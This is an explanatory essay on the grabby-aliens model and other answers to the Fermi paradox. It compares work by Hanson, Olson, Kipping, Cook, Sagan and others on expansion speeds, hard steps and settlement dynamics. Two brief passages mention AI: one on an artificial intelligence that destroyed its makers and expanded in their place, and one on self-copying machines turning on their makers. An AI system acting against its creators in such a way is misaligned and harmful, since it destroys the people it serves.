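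These dates and distances are less certain if humanity is one of the first grabby civilisations. The model uses a simple power law instead of the more realistic formula used to measure how early we are. The power law is accurate to within a factor of two, on average, over most of the range studied, but it is least accurate when most grabby civilisations arise after today, as star formation declines. The empty sky, which is used to estimate the speed of expansion, is also evidence that we are early, so it makes this case more likely.

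### What came from Olson

Hanson and colleagues call their model "a modest variation" on earlier ones by Olson. Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* treats civilisations like bubbles in a liquid starting to boil, which appear at random, grow in all directions and eventually fill the space. Its parameters are the rate at which civilisations appear, their expansion speed, the delay before they visibly change a galaxy, and how much matter they burn and how fast. Olson's 2018 version kept only the appearance rate and the expansion speed, because the others make little difference to what astronomers would see.

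Olson also used humanity's date to fix the rate. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2015) calculated 81 scenarios, combining nine speeds from 0.1c to 0.9c, three ways the appearance of life might change over time, and three assumptions about whether we arrived at an average date or late. In nearly all of them, the nearest visible civilisation would be at least 250 million light years away. At 0.9c, we would see fewer than one on average, however far we looked.

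The selection effect was also in Olson's work. Aaronson reports that Daniel Varga, a reader of Aaronson's blog, described the same basic idea in a comment there in 2008.

Hanson's team added the hard steps, which make our date look surprisingly early, and Hanson takes this as evidence that expanding civilisations exist. Olson's 2015 scenarios instead tied the appearance of such civilisations to the number of Earth-like planets that had formed 4.5 to 6 billion years earlier. Under that assumption, our date is not surprisingly early, so expanding civilisations are not needed to explain it. They can only make us look late, by stopping others from appearing after us. Olson therefore used our date mainly to limit how common they could be. In the 2018 paper, the upper limit is a universe about 63 per cent filled by expanding civilisations, which would put us among the last 7 to 10 per cent of civilisations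 to arise in conditions like ours.

Kipping thinks that relying on the contested hard-steps theory of evolution reduces the model's impact, and he leaves hard steps out of his own model. If we assume that universes with more observers like us are more probable, the most probable universe in his model is again about 63 per cent full. If we instead assume only that we are random members of whatever observers exist, we can infer almost nothing from his model about how full the universe is.

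## What the model assumes about motive, cost and timing

The grabby-aliens model does not represent cost or profit. Hanson and colleagues defend its assumption that some civilisations expand by analogy with Earth's history. Species, cultures and organisations have tended to spread into empty territory when it held resources that helped them multiply, and selection has favoured the behaviour that made them spread, largely regardless of what individuals wanted.

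Hanson and his coauthors also argue that many uncoordinated local events often add up to a steady trend, as when a disease spreads through a population. A setback in one place rarely stops the whole process. Settlers many light years apart would struggle to coordinate, and the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, so they expect expansion to settle at a steady speed. They describe these tendencies as "hardly iron laws of nature" and accept that each civilisation may have only a tiny chance of expanding. A few that did expand would be enough, because each would fill an enormous volume.

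The analogy to species and diseases fits the first launch badly, because a species that lands on an island can eat what it finds there, and a disease spreads without anyone funding it. The model gives the first launch a probability of 1/R but doesn't specify why a civilization would make it.

### How many stay quiet

R is the number of quiet civilisations for each one that becomes grabby, so R is larger if expansion pays less often. Nobody knows its value, but Hanson and colleagues calculate how large it must be for us to have had neighbours.

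If each grabby civilisation ends up with the equivalent of 10,000 Milky Ways, only about one such galaxy in 10,000 produces a grabby civilisation. We can then expect one quiet civilisation in our Galaxy's past only if R is about 10,000. To exist now, a quiet civilisation must also have arisen recently. With n = 6, a civilisation that has already arisen has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of having done so within the last million years. If civilisations last a million years, R must therefore be about 2,300 times larger for us to expect one in our Galaxy now.

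The table gives the paper's rough minimum values of R for n = 6, scaled to other speeds and lifetimes using the paper's rules. Our past light cone is the set of places and times whose light is reaching us now.

| To expect one quiet civilisation | Waves near lightspeed, lifetime 1 million years | Waves at half lightspeed, lifetime 1 million years | Waves near lightspeed, lifetime 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
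| Active somewhere on our past light cone | 1,000 | 250 | 10,000 |
| At any time in our Galaxy's past | 10,000 | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| Active in our Galaxy now | 10 million | 2.5 million | 100 million |

The figures for our Galaxy may be too low. Hanson and colleagues assume an average of 10⁸ stars per galaxy, which implies about 7 × 10¹⁵ stars in a cube one gigaparsec wide. Kipping, working from the measured mass of stars, uses about 10¹⁸. His figure gives about 140 times as many Milky Ways' worth of stars for each grabby civilisation, so R would have to exceed about a million for us to expect one quiet civilisation ever in our Galaxy, and about a billion for one there now.

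Humanity's own chance of becoming grabby is also about 1/R. In a Twitter poll by one of the paper's authors, the median estimate of R for humanity was about 2.5. If R is that low, our Galaxy has probably never had another civilisation.

The astrophysicist Avi Loeb took the paper to mean that our chance of becoming grabby is below one in 10,000, but that does not follow. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that if the Milky Way has had no other civilisation, 10,000 is an upper limit on R, so our chance could be high.

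Hanson and colleagues call the small chances of expansion that go with a large R "depressingly low", because a civilisation may fail to expand by dying out or losing the ability. A large R is much less alarming if civilisations stay home because expansion doesn't pay. They could prosper for a billion years and still count as quiet.

### If expansion rarely pays

Suppose we learned that expansion pays so rarely that R, the ratio of quiet to grabby civilisations, is ten times larger than we had thought. If we had no idea how often civilisations arise, we could keep the model's estimate of the number of grabby ones, which is based on the date at which humanity appeared, and conclude that there are ten times as many quiet ones as we had thought. The predicted pattern of settlement would stay the same.

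If biology had already told us how often civilisations arise, there would instead be ten times fewer grabby ones, and they would take longer to fill the universe. For n = 6, the number of waves that have started by date t grows as t⁶/R. In coordinates that expand with the universe, the volume each wave has reached grows roughly as s³t, where s is its speed. While little of space is full, the filled share therefore grows as

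s³t⁷/R

A tenfold rise in R delays the filling by a factor of 10^(1/7), or about 1.39. If our date would otherwise be middling, this delay would put us among the earliest 7 per cent or so of civilisations, because early arrivals are rare when n is 6. A hundredfold rise would put us among the earliest 1 per cent, and the deadline would no longer make our date look ordinary. The formula uses the simulation's simplified history of the universe, and the real universe's accelerating expansion would delay the filling further.

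In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook assumes that at least 1 per cent of civilisations become grabby, because matter and energy are useful for almost any aim. Even extinction might not prevent expansion, because an artificial intelligence that destroyed its makers could expand in their place. But a civilisation that wants resources may be unwilling to wait for them or unable to control them. By capping R at about 100, Cook leaves out the possibility that expansion is almost never worthwhile.

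If nobody expands, settlers set no deadline for other civilisations to appear. The empty sky then needs no further explanation, but the model can't explain why we appeared when we did or predict when we will meet anyone. Something else could still set a deadline. In one of Cook's examples, one civilisation in a thousand triggers vacuum decay, and the bubbles eventually consume about half of space without any investor needing to fund their spread.

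According to Hanson's 2024 post, Kipping then preferred a view close to this one. On Kipping's view, planets around small stars never produce creatures like us, which would explain when we appeared, and aggressive expansion "just doesn't happen for some reason". Hanson answered that if intelligence is common among the observable universe's 10²⁴ or so stars, the chance of a civilisation expanding must be absurdly small. He thought the biological and economic pressures to expand were obvious, but they are not obvious for a first launch.

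### Whether cost keeps the waves slow

The model does not explain the empty sky well if expansion waves move slower than about a third of lightspeed. In the earlier example of settlers hopping between stars, the best wave moved at only 0.08c, so costs might seem to rule the model out.

The model depends on the speed of expansion between galaxies, though, because each grabby civilisation ends up with a region hundreds of millions of light years across. If probes cross 3 million light years at 0.9c, and settlers then spend 1.5 million years filling the new galaxy before sending more, the wave still averages 0.62c. The average falls below a third of lightspeed only if each stop takes more than about 5.7 million years.

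An investor might pay to settle a nearby star, but profit could hardly justify sending probes to other galaxies, so whoever sent them would need a different motive. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 5 million years to arrive, and its first signal would take another 2.5 million years to come back. Even if the mission returned a year's output of 200 billion Sun-like stars, a 500-tonne payload would break even only at a discount rate below about 0.0007 per cent a year.

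A single system that sends probes to another galaxy might be enough to spread settlement there. If 100 billion systems in a settled galaxy each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of sending probes, the chance that none would do so is e⁻¹⁰⁰. Differences in motive therefore can't easily confine settlers to one galaxy, but an obstacle that faces all of them could. If fleets were lost at the rate assumed for settlers hopping between stars, none could reach Andromeda, and each civilisation would fill its own galaxy and stop. The model's deadline therefore depends on probes that survive voyages of millions of years.

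Loeb objected that speeds near that of light require unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson replied that aliens might be millions or billions of years ahead of us, that promising designs for 0.15c already exist, and that he and his coauthors had inferred the high speed from data, not assumed it. But that inference holds only if visible grabby civilisations exist. If engineers established that no civilisation could expand faster than 0.2c, the right response would be to doubt that such civilisations exist, since the chance of an empty sky in a half-full universe would be about 5 × 10⁻³⁸.

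Such a limit would also answer Kipping's complaint, in the video Hanson was discussing, that no experiment could falsify the claim that aliens expand very fast. Hanson expects that, well before we see any aliens, we will learn how fast ships can travel, first from engineering studies and later from our own voyages. A finding that expansion waves can travel at 0.9c would be consistent with the model, but it would not show that anyone has launched one.

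The model also assumes that all waves travel at the same speed. Hanson and colleagues suggest that a more realistic version could let speed vary with local resources and obstacles, and let some regions stop expanding or die. The next table applies Olson's formula to a case where slow waves accompany fast ones that have filled half the universe.

| Waves at 0.1c for each one at 0.9c | Chance of an empty sky |
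|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 4.5% |
| 10 | about 1 in 17,000 |

Slow waves of settlement add almost nothing to the filled volume but stay visible for billions of years before they arrive. If cost determines speed, slow waves should be more common than fast ones, because a 500-tonne payload with a fusion brake needs about 1,300 times as much launch energy at 0.5c as at 0.1c. That would be a problem for the model, since we see no such waves, unless slow settlers nearly always stay in their own galaxy, where their effects would be much harder to see from afar.

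### When the first ship leaves

Hanson and colleagues assume that a civilisation that becomes grabby does so within about ten million years of reaching our level. Economic growth at home and the wait for better engines would delay a launch by only a few thousand years, so neither conflicts with this assumption.

Even if every grabby civilisation waited a billion years before launching, the model's dates would shift by only about 7 per cent, because our present date would correspond to launches 14.8 billion years after the Big Bang instead of 13.8 billion.

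A civilisation that cared only about its eventual size would also have little reason to hurry, unless it had a rival nearby. Cook calculates that a 100-year delay reduces the volume a civilisation expanding at half lightspeed could reach by about 0.0000019 per cent. At that rate, a delay of ten million years would reduce it by about 0.2 per cent.

Whether the decision to stay is permanent matters more than the length of the delay. If each civilisation decides once and permanently, the launch is like a step that a planet can attempt only once, and it affects only R. If each generation decides afresh, even a very small yearly chance of launching adds up. At one in a billion a year, a civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of launching if it lasts ten million years and a 63 per cent chance if it lasts a billion. These figures illustrate Hart's objection to explanations based on motive. Unprofitability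 can keep R high only if civilisations are short-lived or if almost nobody in them ever wants to leave for another reason.

If the usual wait for a launch were much longer than the time civilisations had, the launch would itself be a hard step and n would rise by one. Grabby civilisations would then start closer together in time.

### Without the hard steps

The main reason to believe in the deadline is that humanity looks early, and it looks early mainly because of the hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills and colleagues question the reasoning that led Carter to propose those steps. Carter could think of no particular reason why intelligent life, if it usually evolves quickly, would have taken so long to evolve on Earth.

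Mills and colleagues suggest that complex cells, animals and humans may each have had to wait until the planet had changed enough to support them. On this view, we live late in Earth's habitable life because the narrow window for beings like us opened late.

Mills and colleagues also doubt that evolution's unique events must have been improbable. Researchers often identify hard steps by looking for things that happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells, and rule out traits like image-forming eyes, which have evolved perhaps 40 times. But a trait can also look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. In eight publications they surveyed, the number of proposed hard steps ranged from two to ten, and only the origins of life and of humans appeared on every list.

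Mills and colleagues say they have formulated a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not falsified it. If they are right, the date of our appearance may need little explanation, and it would no longer be evidence that grabby civilisations exist.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older view partly on the ground that it most simply explains why we see no other intelligent life. On that view, very few planets are lucky enough to produce it. This argument assumes that we would see other civilisations if they were common. Someone who thinks expansion almost never pays has less reason to assume that, so part of the evidence for hard steps depends on the incentives to expand.

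Civilisations could be very unlikely to arise even without several hard steps. Hanson says he finds a version of "rare Earth" much easier to believe than Kipping's tiny chance of expansion. Earth's circumstances may be extremely unusual, or early life may get one chance to take the right form and nearly always fail. One-off chances like these do not raise n, so they would explain the empty sky without making our date look early.

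### Kipping's version

Kipping's model, which needs neither hard steps nor our early date, has three parameters. They are the rate λ at which each galaxy launches a wave, the wave's speed u, and the earliest date at which a launch is possible. A galaxy remains untouched only if it has launched no wave itself and none has reached it. If T is the time since launches became possible and g is the number of galaxies per unit volume, then in a universe that did not expand, the filled share would be

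f = 1 − e^(−X), with X = λT + (π/3)gλu³T⁴

The term λT counts the galaxy's own launches. The other term counts waves from elsewhere, and grows as T⁴ because the number of launches grows with T and the volume each wave covers grows with T³. Kipping's results come from a version that accounts for the expansion of the universe.

Kipping considers two starting dates for launches. If rocky planets could form almost immediately and civilisations took as long to arise as ours did, launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. The more cautious date is 7.3 billion years. It adds the same 4.5 billion years to the formation of Kepler-444, a star with five rocky planets that formed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old. For waves at a tenth of lightspeed, the earlier date gives Kipping's figure of one launch per million galaxies for a half-full universe, and the later date gives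 one per 240,000. For waves near lightspeed, one launch per billion galaxies is enough from the earlier date. Only ten times as many launches would take the universe from half full to 99.9 per cent full.

The table uses these results to show the largest share of civilisations that could launch, from the earlier date, without filling more than half the universe. It uses Kipping's figure of 10¹¹ stars per galaxy.

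| Civilisations arise at | Waves at 0.1c | Waves near lightspeed |
|---|---|---|
| One star in a million | 1 in 10¹¹ | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| One star per galaxy | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| One star per million galaxies | all of them | 1 in 1,000 |

If civilisations are common, as they might be if Mills and colleagues are right, expansion has to be extremely rare, and poor returns alone would probably not keep it that rare. If civilisations arise only once in a million galaxies, all of them could expand at a tenth of lightspeed and the universe would still be half empty. Kipping's rate λ combines the chance that a civilisation arises with the chance that it expands, so we can't tell from a low value which of the two is small.

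The limits would be much stricter if the waves were visible. By Olson's formula, if visible waves expanding at 0.1c had filled 0.3 per cent or more of the universe, we would have less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. Filling 0.3 per cent corresponds to about one launch per 230 million galaxies.

### Reasoning from being here

Kipping's conclusions about how full the universe is depend on which of two assumptions he makes about observers. He can infer almost nothing from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to possible universes with more observers like us, favours a universe about 63 per cent full.

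The figure of 63 per cent comes from a trade-off, because a higher λ lets more observers like us arise but leaves them less open space. Suppose their number would be proportional to λ if all space stayed open. The share still open is e^(−kλ), where k is a constant that depends on the speed and the start date, so their total number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This is largest when kλ = 1, and the filled share is then 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

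SIA also favours a large R. A universe with ten times as many quiet civilisations for each grabby one has ten times as many observers like us, and so gets ten times the weight. Someone who reasons this way should think it likelier that only a small fraction of civilisations expand, but should also expect many civilisations in total. Kipping argues that SIA supports expanding waves too, because it would predict a crowded universe if nothing suppressed observers, and we do not see one. He adds that things other than waves could suppress observers.

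Cook applied both assumptions to a fuller model, with uncertainty about the number of hard steps, planet lifetimes and expansion speeds. The next table shows the probability that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no grabby civilisations. The SSA figures include only observers in non-grabby civilisations, the group Hanson and colleagues implicitly use.

| Cook's starting assumption about hard steps | SIA | SSA |
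|---|---|---|
| Probably few | under 0.1% | 64% |
| Intermediate | under 0.1% | 85% |
| Probably more | under 0.1% | 92% |

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), Cook agrees with Hanson and colleagues that grabby civilisations almost certainly exist, but under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) he concludes that they probably do not. He prefers to ask how we should act instead of what we should believe. On that approach, someone who wants to maximise total welfare should act as if grabby civilisations almost certainly exist, while someone who wants to maximise average welfare should act as if we are alone, unless trade with other civilisations would be very profitable.

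Cook also thinks Hanson and colleagues may have made an error. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing us with life on planets that last about as long as Earth, but judge us early by comparing us with all civilisations. We are not particularly early compared with life on planets like ours, and if we compare ourselves with all civilisations, our presence on a short-lived planet is evidence against many hard steps. With six hard steps, a planet that lasts 100 billion years is 20⁶, or 64 million, times as likely to produce a civilisation as one that lasts 5 billion years. With one step, it is only 20 times as likely. If the two kinds of planet are equally common, our being on the short-lived kind strongly favours one step over six.

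Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias, that the critique restates his own point that without a deadline, we have to accept either few hard steps or short-lived planets. He is right that the example with two kinds of planet leaves out the deadline, which would stop most civilisations on the long-lived planets from ever arising.

Cook's full model, however, includes a deadline and still favours short-lived planets. Hanson blames its starting assumptions, which set the median for the longest time any planet stays habitable at about 10 billion years. He puts the median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion. When Cook raised the starting median to 500 billion, SSA still gave about a 58 per cent chance that we are alone. Hanson replied that a deadline can't work in those cases because they contain too few grabby civilisations. A deadline could therefore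 explain why we appeared when we did, but Hanson's reply is no reason to think that enough grabby civilisations exist to set one.

Evidence about planets could narrow the disagreement. In a version of the model with broad starting assumptions, Cook required the longest-lived habitable planets to last at least 30 billion years. The SSA probability that we are alone was 59 per cent, or 40 per cent if we ignore the empty sky, in case we have overlooked something, and count only the fact that we are not inside a grabby civilisation. Cook therefore thinks that finding out whether planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life would be very valuable to anyone who reasons by SSA.

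## Accounts on which civilisations expand little or not at all

The grabby-aliens model needs only a few civilisations that start to expand and never stop. Several other explanations of the empty sky don't need any. In some, waves of settlement start but then spread very slowly, break up or die out. In others, civilisations stay near home because they prefer to or because they have to. If one of these explanations is right, the Galaxy could have many inhabitants, and we would not need a deadline to explain its emptiness near us.

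### Settlement as slow diffusion

Sagan and Newman accused Hart of confusing the speed of a ship with the speed of a settlement wave. A new colony has to grow before it can launch its own ships, and the wave pauses until then. Eric Jones simulated the process in the 1970s and found that the wave moved at about 6 per cent of the ships' speed. If the ships travelled at a tenth of lightspeed, settlers would still cross the Galaxy in under 20 million years.

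Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, an early version of an article they published in 1981, calculated a far slower wave. They used equations from ecology that also describe how muskrats spread across central Europe after people introduced them there in 1905. Settlers move from crowded worlds to emptier neighbours, and each world's population grows until the world is full. In the interior, the neighbours are as full as home, so only the worlds at the edge send anyone out. The edge advances at roughly

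v ≈ d × √(gE/6)

where d is the distance between neighbouring habitable systems, g is the yearly growth rate of the population, and E is the fraction of a world's population that leaves for the next system each year. The speed of the ships does not appear in the formula, because the wave spends nearly all its time waiting for colonies to fill up. Newman and Sagan remark that even travel faster than light would hardly change the result.

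In one model of interstellar settlement, habitable systems lie about 10 light years apart, populations grow by 0.01 per cent a year, and one person in 100 million emigrates each year. That is roughly one ship of 10,000 people every century from a planet as populous as ours. The wave of settlement then moves at about 1.2 kilometres a second, some 14 times slower than Voyager 1. It takes about 2.4 million years to cross one gap between systems and 25 billion years to cross the Galaxy, nearly twice the Galaxy's age. The astronomer Frank Drake later listed this slowness among the possible reasons why no colonists have come.

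Newman and Sagan (1981) concluded that settlers from the nearest civilisation could have reached Earth only if that civilisation had lasted more than 30 million years. By then it would have settled more than 200,000 planetary systems. With no population growth, it would have needed 13 billion years. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) gives the 1981 article's limit as 3 million years of settlement and reaches a different conclusion.

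Newman and Sagan gave a reason for the low growth rate. A civilisation growing at 2 per cent a year and spreading at the speed of light would fill every habitable planet within about 160 light years in 500 years, and its growth would then have to slow. They inferred that any civilisation that lasts must have learned to keep its numbers steady. They added that its members might have abolished ageing, and that people who expect to live almost for ever have much to lose on a dangerous voyage.

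But the result depends heavily on the inputs. If populations grow by 2 per cent a year and about three people in 10,000 emigrate each year, the rate at which Europeans moved to North America in the eighteenth century, the same formula gives a hundredth of lightspeed, and the wave crosses the Galaxy in 10 million years. Newman and Sagan thought that so much emigration between the stars would cost far too much. They are probably right about ships full of people, but self-replicating probes need no emigrants. The formula also uses one growth rate for every world, and a full planet whose population has stopped growing is a poor guide to how fast a small colony would grow in an empty system.

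The model also assumes that civilisations send out settlers because of crowding. Jason Wright and colleagues objected in 2014 that emigration to other stars could hardly relieve crowding, and that crowding probably does not explain most human migrations on Earth. The motives discussed in earlier sections, such as information, insurance and selection among settlers, do not require a growing population at home.

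### Colonies that lose interest

In *The Fermi Paradox*, Landis (1998) assumed that ships are fast but have a maximum range, and that signals take so long to travel between stars that each colony soon develops its own culture. Each colony has a probability P of becoming a coloniser, which settles the stars within its reach, and otherwise it settles none. Physicists call this a percolation problem, because the same mathematics describes whether water can pass through porous rock.

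Suppose every star has six neighbours within range, as on a cubic grid. A new colony was founded from one of them, so it has five left to settle. If it is a coloniser, it settles all five, and each becomes a coloniser with probability P, giving 5P new colonisers on average. When P is below 0.2, each generation has fewer colonisers than the last and settlement dies out. The true threshold on such a grid is higher, at about 0.31, because separate branches of the settlement often reach the same stars.

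Well below the threshold, a civilisation remains tiny. If P is 0.1, a founding world that settles all its neighbours leads to at most 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 colonies on average. Near the threshold, settled and empty regions of every size coexist, and Earth could easily lie in an empty one. Above the threshold, settlers reach nearly everywhere, leaving only small gaps surrounded by colonies that do not expand. The chance that all six of a star's neighbours are such non-expanding colonies is (1 − P)⁶, which is one in 64 if P is 0.5 and one in a million if P is 0.9.

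This explanation allows for many more exceptions than one that requires every alien to prefer contemplation to expansion. Nearly a third of all colonies could be eager to expand and the Galaxy would still be mostly empty. But the explanation assumes that a colony's attitude to expansion is independent of its founders'. If colonisers tend to found colonies of colonisers, the relevant P is that of the most expansionist lineage, and by frontier selection a single lineage above the threshold would spread without limit.

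The attitude must also be permanent. If each stay-at-home colony had a 1 per cent chance of changing its mind every 10,000 years, 63 per cent of them would have become colonisers after a million years, which is twice the threshold.

Hair and Hedman tested whether expansion leaves large gaps, using a three-dimensional simulation described in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012). In runs covering 250,000 years and a wide range of settings, most large gaps eventually filled, and the largest that remained was about 30 light years across. They thought that neighbours so close would have discovered us by now, since we have been broadcasting for about a century.

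### Settlements that die

Stars near the Sun drift past each other at about 30 kilometres a second, or one light year every 10,000 years, but Newman, Sagan and Landis all treated the stars as fixed. This drift is about 25 times faster than the wave of settlement in Newman and Sagan's model, so a colony that simply waited would be carried into new neighbourhoods faster than the model's settlers could reach them.

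Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues include this motion in a model that leaves out motives. Every settled system launches a probe at the nearest suitable empty system as soon as it can. The inputs are the probes' range and speed, the time needed to build one, the density and speed of the stars, and the fraction f of systems that settlers can use. This fraction may be small, a possibility they call the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel about a world that looks habitable but that people cannot live on.

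If the stars did not move, whether settlement could spread would depend on the probes' range and on f, the fraction of star systems that are suitable. Near the Sun, about 9.6 stars lie within 10 light years of any point. Numerical experiments with random points show that nearly all suitable systems join into one network once each has, on average, about 3.7 other suitable systems within range. At a range of 10 light years, f must therefore be at least 0.38. If only one star in ten is suitable, probes need a range of almost 16 light years, and if only one in a hundred is, they need 34.

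Because stars move, falling below this threshold only delays settlement. With a range of 10 light years and f at 0.01, a settled system meets a suitable one about every 1.4 million years. A single civilisation would need about 36 doublings to reach 100 billion systems, so it could take 270 million years over each doubling and still finish within 10 billion years. The fastest stars carry settlers at about 100 kilometres a second, fast enough to cross the Galaxy in 300 million years whatever the range of the probes. So neither short-range ships nor scarce worlds can delay a settlement wave for the age of the Galaxy. This is a strong result against the stalling models because it assumes only ships that we could nearly build.

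The explanation that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues offer instead is that settlements die. A settlement counts as dead once it can no longer launch probes, whether because of extinction, exhausted resources or a permanent change of culture. Let Tₛ be the average lifetime of a settlement and Tₗ the average wait before it can launch at another suitable system. The settled share X of suitable systems then changes at the rate

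dX/dt = X(1 − X)/Tₗ − X/Tₛ

The positive term counts new settlements, which need an empty target, and the negative term counts deaths. The two balance when

X = 1 − Tₗ/Tₛ

In this steady state, each settlement founds an average of one successor before it dies. If settlements die before they can launch, the share falls to zero.

If f = 0.03, the range is 10 light years and a settlement lasts a million years, a settled system gets a chance to launch about every 346,000 years, or roughly three times in that period. About two of the three targets are already occupied, so about 65 per cent of suitable systems have settlers at any time. Even so, a given suitable system has a roughly 10 to 15 per cent chance of having had no settlers for the past million years. Earth could be such a system in a well-populated Galaxy.

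However, a million years is a short time to explain. The chance that a system has stayed empty for H years, e^(−HX/Tₗ), falls exponentially as H grows. The table shows how closely a settlement's lifetime must match the launch interval, here 346,000 years, for Earth to have had at least a 10 per cent chance of being left alone.

| Time for which Earth has had no settlers | Lifetimes that allow this |
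|---|---|
| 1 million years | 346,000 to 1.7 million years |
| 10 million years | 346,000 to 376,000 years |
| 100 million years | 346,000 to 349,000 years |

Over 100 million years, the explanation works only if settlements last almost exactly long enough to replace themselves. The period it has to cover depends on what traces old settlers would leave. According to work by Schmidt and Frank that the model relies on, an industrial civilisation in Earth's deep past might survive only as odd chemical or isotopic traces in the rock. Settlers who came 4 billion years ago and lasted 10,000 years would almost certainly be undetectable. But in this model settlers return repeatedly, and the most recent visit is the one geologists would find.

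In one simulation, settlements lasted 125,000 years and had to wait 210,000 on average to launch, so by the formula they should all have died out. Instead, clusters of a few dozen systems that happened to be close together kept resettling each other, with large empty regions between them. A system had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without settlers. This version of the explanation is easier to accept, because Earth would be in one of the empty regions, which make up most of the Galaxy.

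Machines would probably fill those regions. Kipping notes that differences between worlds should matter much less to self-replicating probes than to living settlers, since probes can use almost any asteroid belt. If f is close to 1, the wait between launches is only the time needed to build a probe. With a building time of 100 years and a lifetime of a million years, settlers would occupy all but about one system in 10,000, and any gap would close within centuries. In the model, every settlement also has the same average prospects. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues acknowledge that if settlements differed, the fastest expanders would probably dominate.

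### One exception is enough

Wright and colleagues coined the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake that Hart had found in explanations based on motive. In Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox*, Wright applies the term to the assumption that every member of every alien species will always choose not to settle other stars. Shulman makes the same objection about economics, arguing that an explanation based on poor returns would require "extreme convergence".

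The strength of the objection depends on whether civilisations hold back independently. Suppose the Galaxy has had 1,000 civilisations, each with a one in 200 chance of wanting to expand. If their preferences were independent, the chance that none wanted to expand would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 150. With 10,000 civilisations, it would be about one in 10²². Explanations based on preference are meant to allow civilisations to be common, but if preferences are independent, these explanations rapidly become less plausible as the number of civilisations grows.

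A physical limit on interstellar expansion applies to every civilisation, whatever it chooses to do. Suppose we think there is a one-in-five chance that no machine can cross interstellar space and then rebuild an industry from raw rock. The chance that no civilisation has spread through the Galaxy is then at least one in five, whether there have been 10,000 civilisations or only one.

Economic limits fall between the two. All investors face long waits because the distances and the speed of light are the same for everyone, but they differ in their discount rates, their wealth and how much they want a return. On the earlier figures, a ship at a thousandth of lightspeed pays only if investors discount at less than about 0.9 per cent a year. That requirement could easily deter 99 civilisations in a hundred but not the other one, and it would not deter refugees, missionaries or people who simply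 want to go.

Cost would hold back every civilisation only if it were extreme. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite an estimate by Ashworth for a ship of 10 million tonnes that carries 10,000 people at a twentieth of lightspeed. It would need about 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules, or about six years of output from an economy of 900 billion people spread across a planetary system. They suggest that expansion might be too expensive for any civilisation, particularly if many colonies fail. That is plausible for such ships, but the 500-tonne payload in the earlier example needs about 13,000 times less energy.

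### Growth that cannot last

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in 2009 that no civilisation can sustain exponential growth for long, because resources are finite. Hart's reasoning, by contrast, assumes a civilisation that grows until it fills the Galaxy. According to *The 'Sustainability Solution' to the Fermi Paradox*, Baum's summary of the argument, civilisations that grow unsustainably may inevitably collapse, so a galactic empire would rise and fall too fast for us to notice. The survivors would be those that learned to grow slowly. Dutil and Dumas (2009), in *Sustainability*, made a similar case by adding up the resources of the Solar System.

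Waste heat alone would eventually end exponential growth on any planet, but a civilisation could fill a galaxy without growing fast. If it doubled its number of settled stars once every 700,000 years, a growth rate of 0.0001 per cent a year, it would have 100 billion of them after about 25 million years. Each colony could live on its own star's light and never grow once it was established.

Collapse also limits expansion less between stars than on one planet. If a colony ruins itself, its neighbours several light years away need not follow, and they can resettle the ruined system. In the steady state of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, collapse lowers the share of settled systems but empties the Galaxy only if colonies nearly always collapse before they can launch new settlers.

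The argument best explains why a civilisation might never launch its first starship. A civilisation that reaches the limits of its planet within a few centuries of industrialising might collapse, or choose a steady state, before it has built one. All civilisations face such limits, but some could respond by moving industry into space, which would give them most of what they need for a starship.

### Technology that levels off

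Corbet assumes as a general rule that the dullest explanation physics allows is the most likely to be right. He infers that the Galaxy has a modest number of civilisations, since being alone would make us extraordinary, and that technology reaches a plateau somewhat above our own level, at which nobody can travel faster than light or enclose a star in solar collectors. As signs of a plateau, he cites a study that found papers and patents becoming less disruptive, and the fall in American energy use per person since 1979. These are thin evidence for a permanent limit, and the world's total energy use is still rising.

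The plateau would be a physical limit shared by all civilisations, so if the plateau ruled out starships, the monocultural objection would not apply. But Corbet accepts that technology not far beyond ours could probably send robots to other stars, and argues that civilisations would send few because they lack a motive. In his account, they explore to gain knowledge, and they gain less with each civilisation they find at the same plateau. The main deterrent is the danger that intelligent, self-copying machines will turn on their makers. Exploration stops once the fear of this outweighs the knowledge to be gained.

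He illustrates this with 100,000 civilisations spread evenly through the Galaxy, each of which loses interest after meeting 100 others. If probes spread at a thousandth of lightspeed, the first civilisation to explore a region will have met 100 others after about 1.85 million years, when its probes have spread some 1,800 light years. By then it will have explored about 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy.

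On these figures, however, Earth would still be visited. If each of 100,000 civilisations explored 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy, a typical star would receive probes from 100 of them. Corbet expects later civilisations to find themselves inside an earlier explorer's region and not to send probes. Even so, about 1,000 such regions would cover the whole Galaxy, including the Solar System. To explain why Earth is unvisited, the account also needs Corbet's suggestion that neighbours usually detect each other's stray radio signals first and never build probes.

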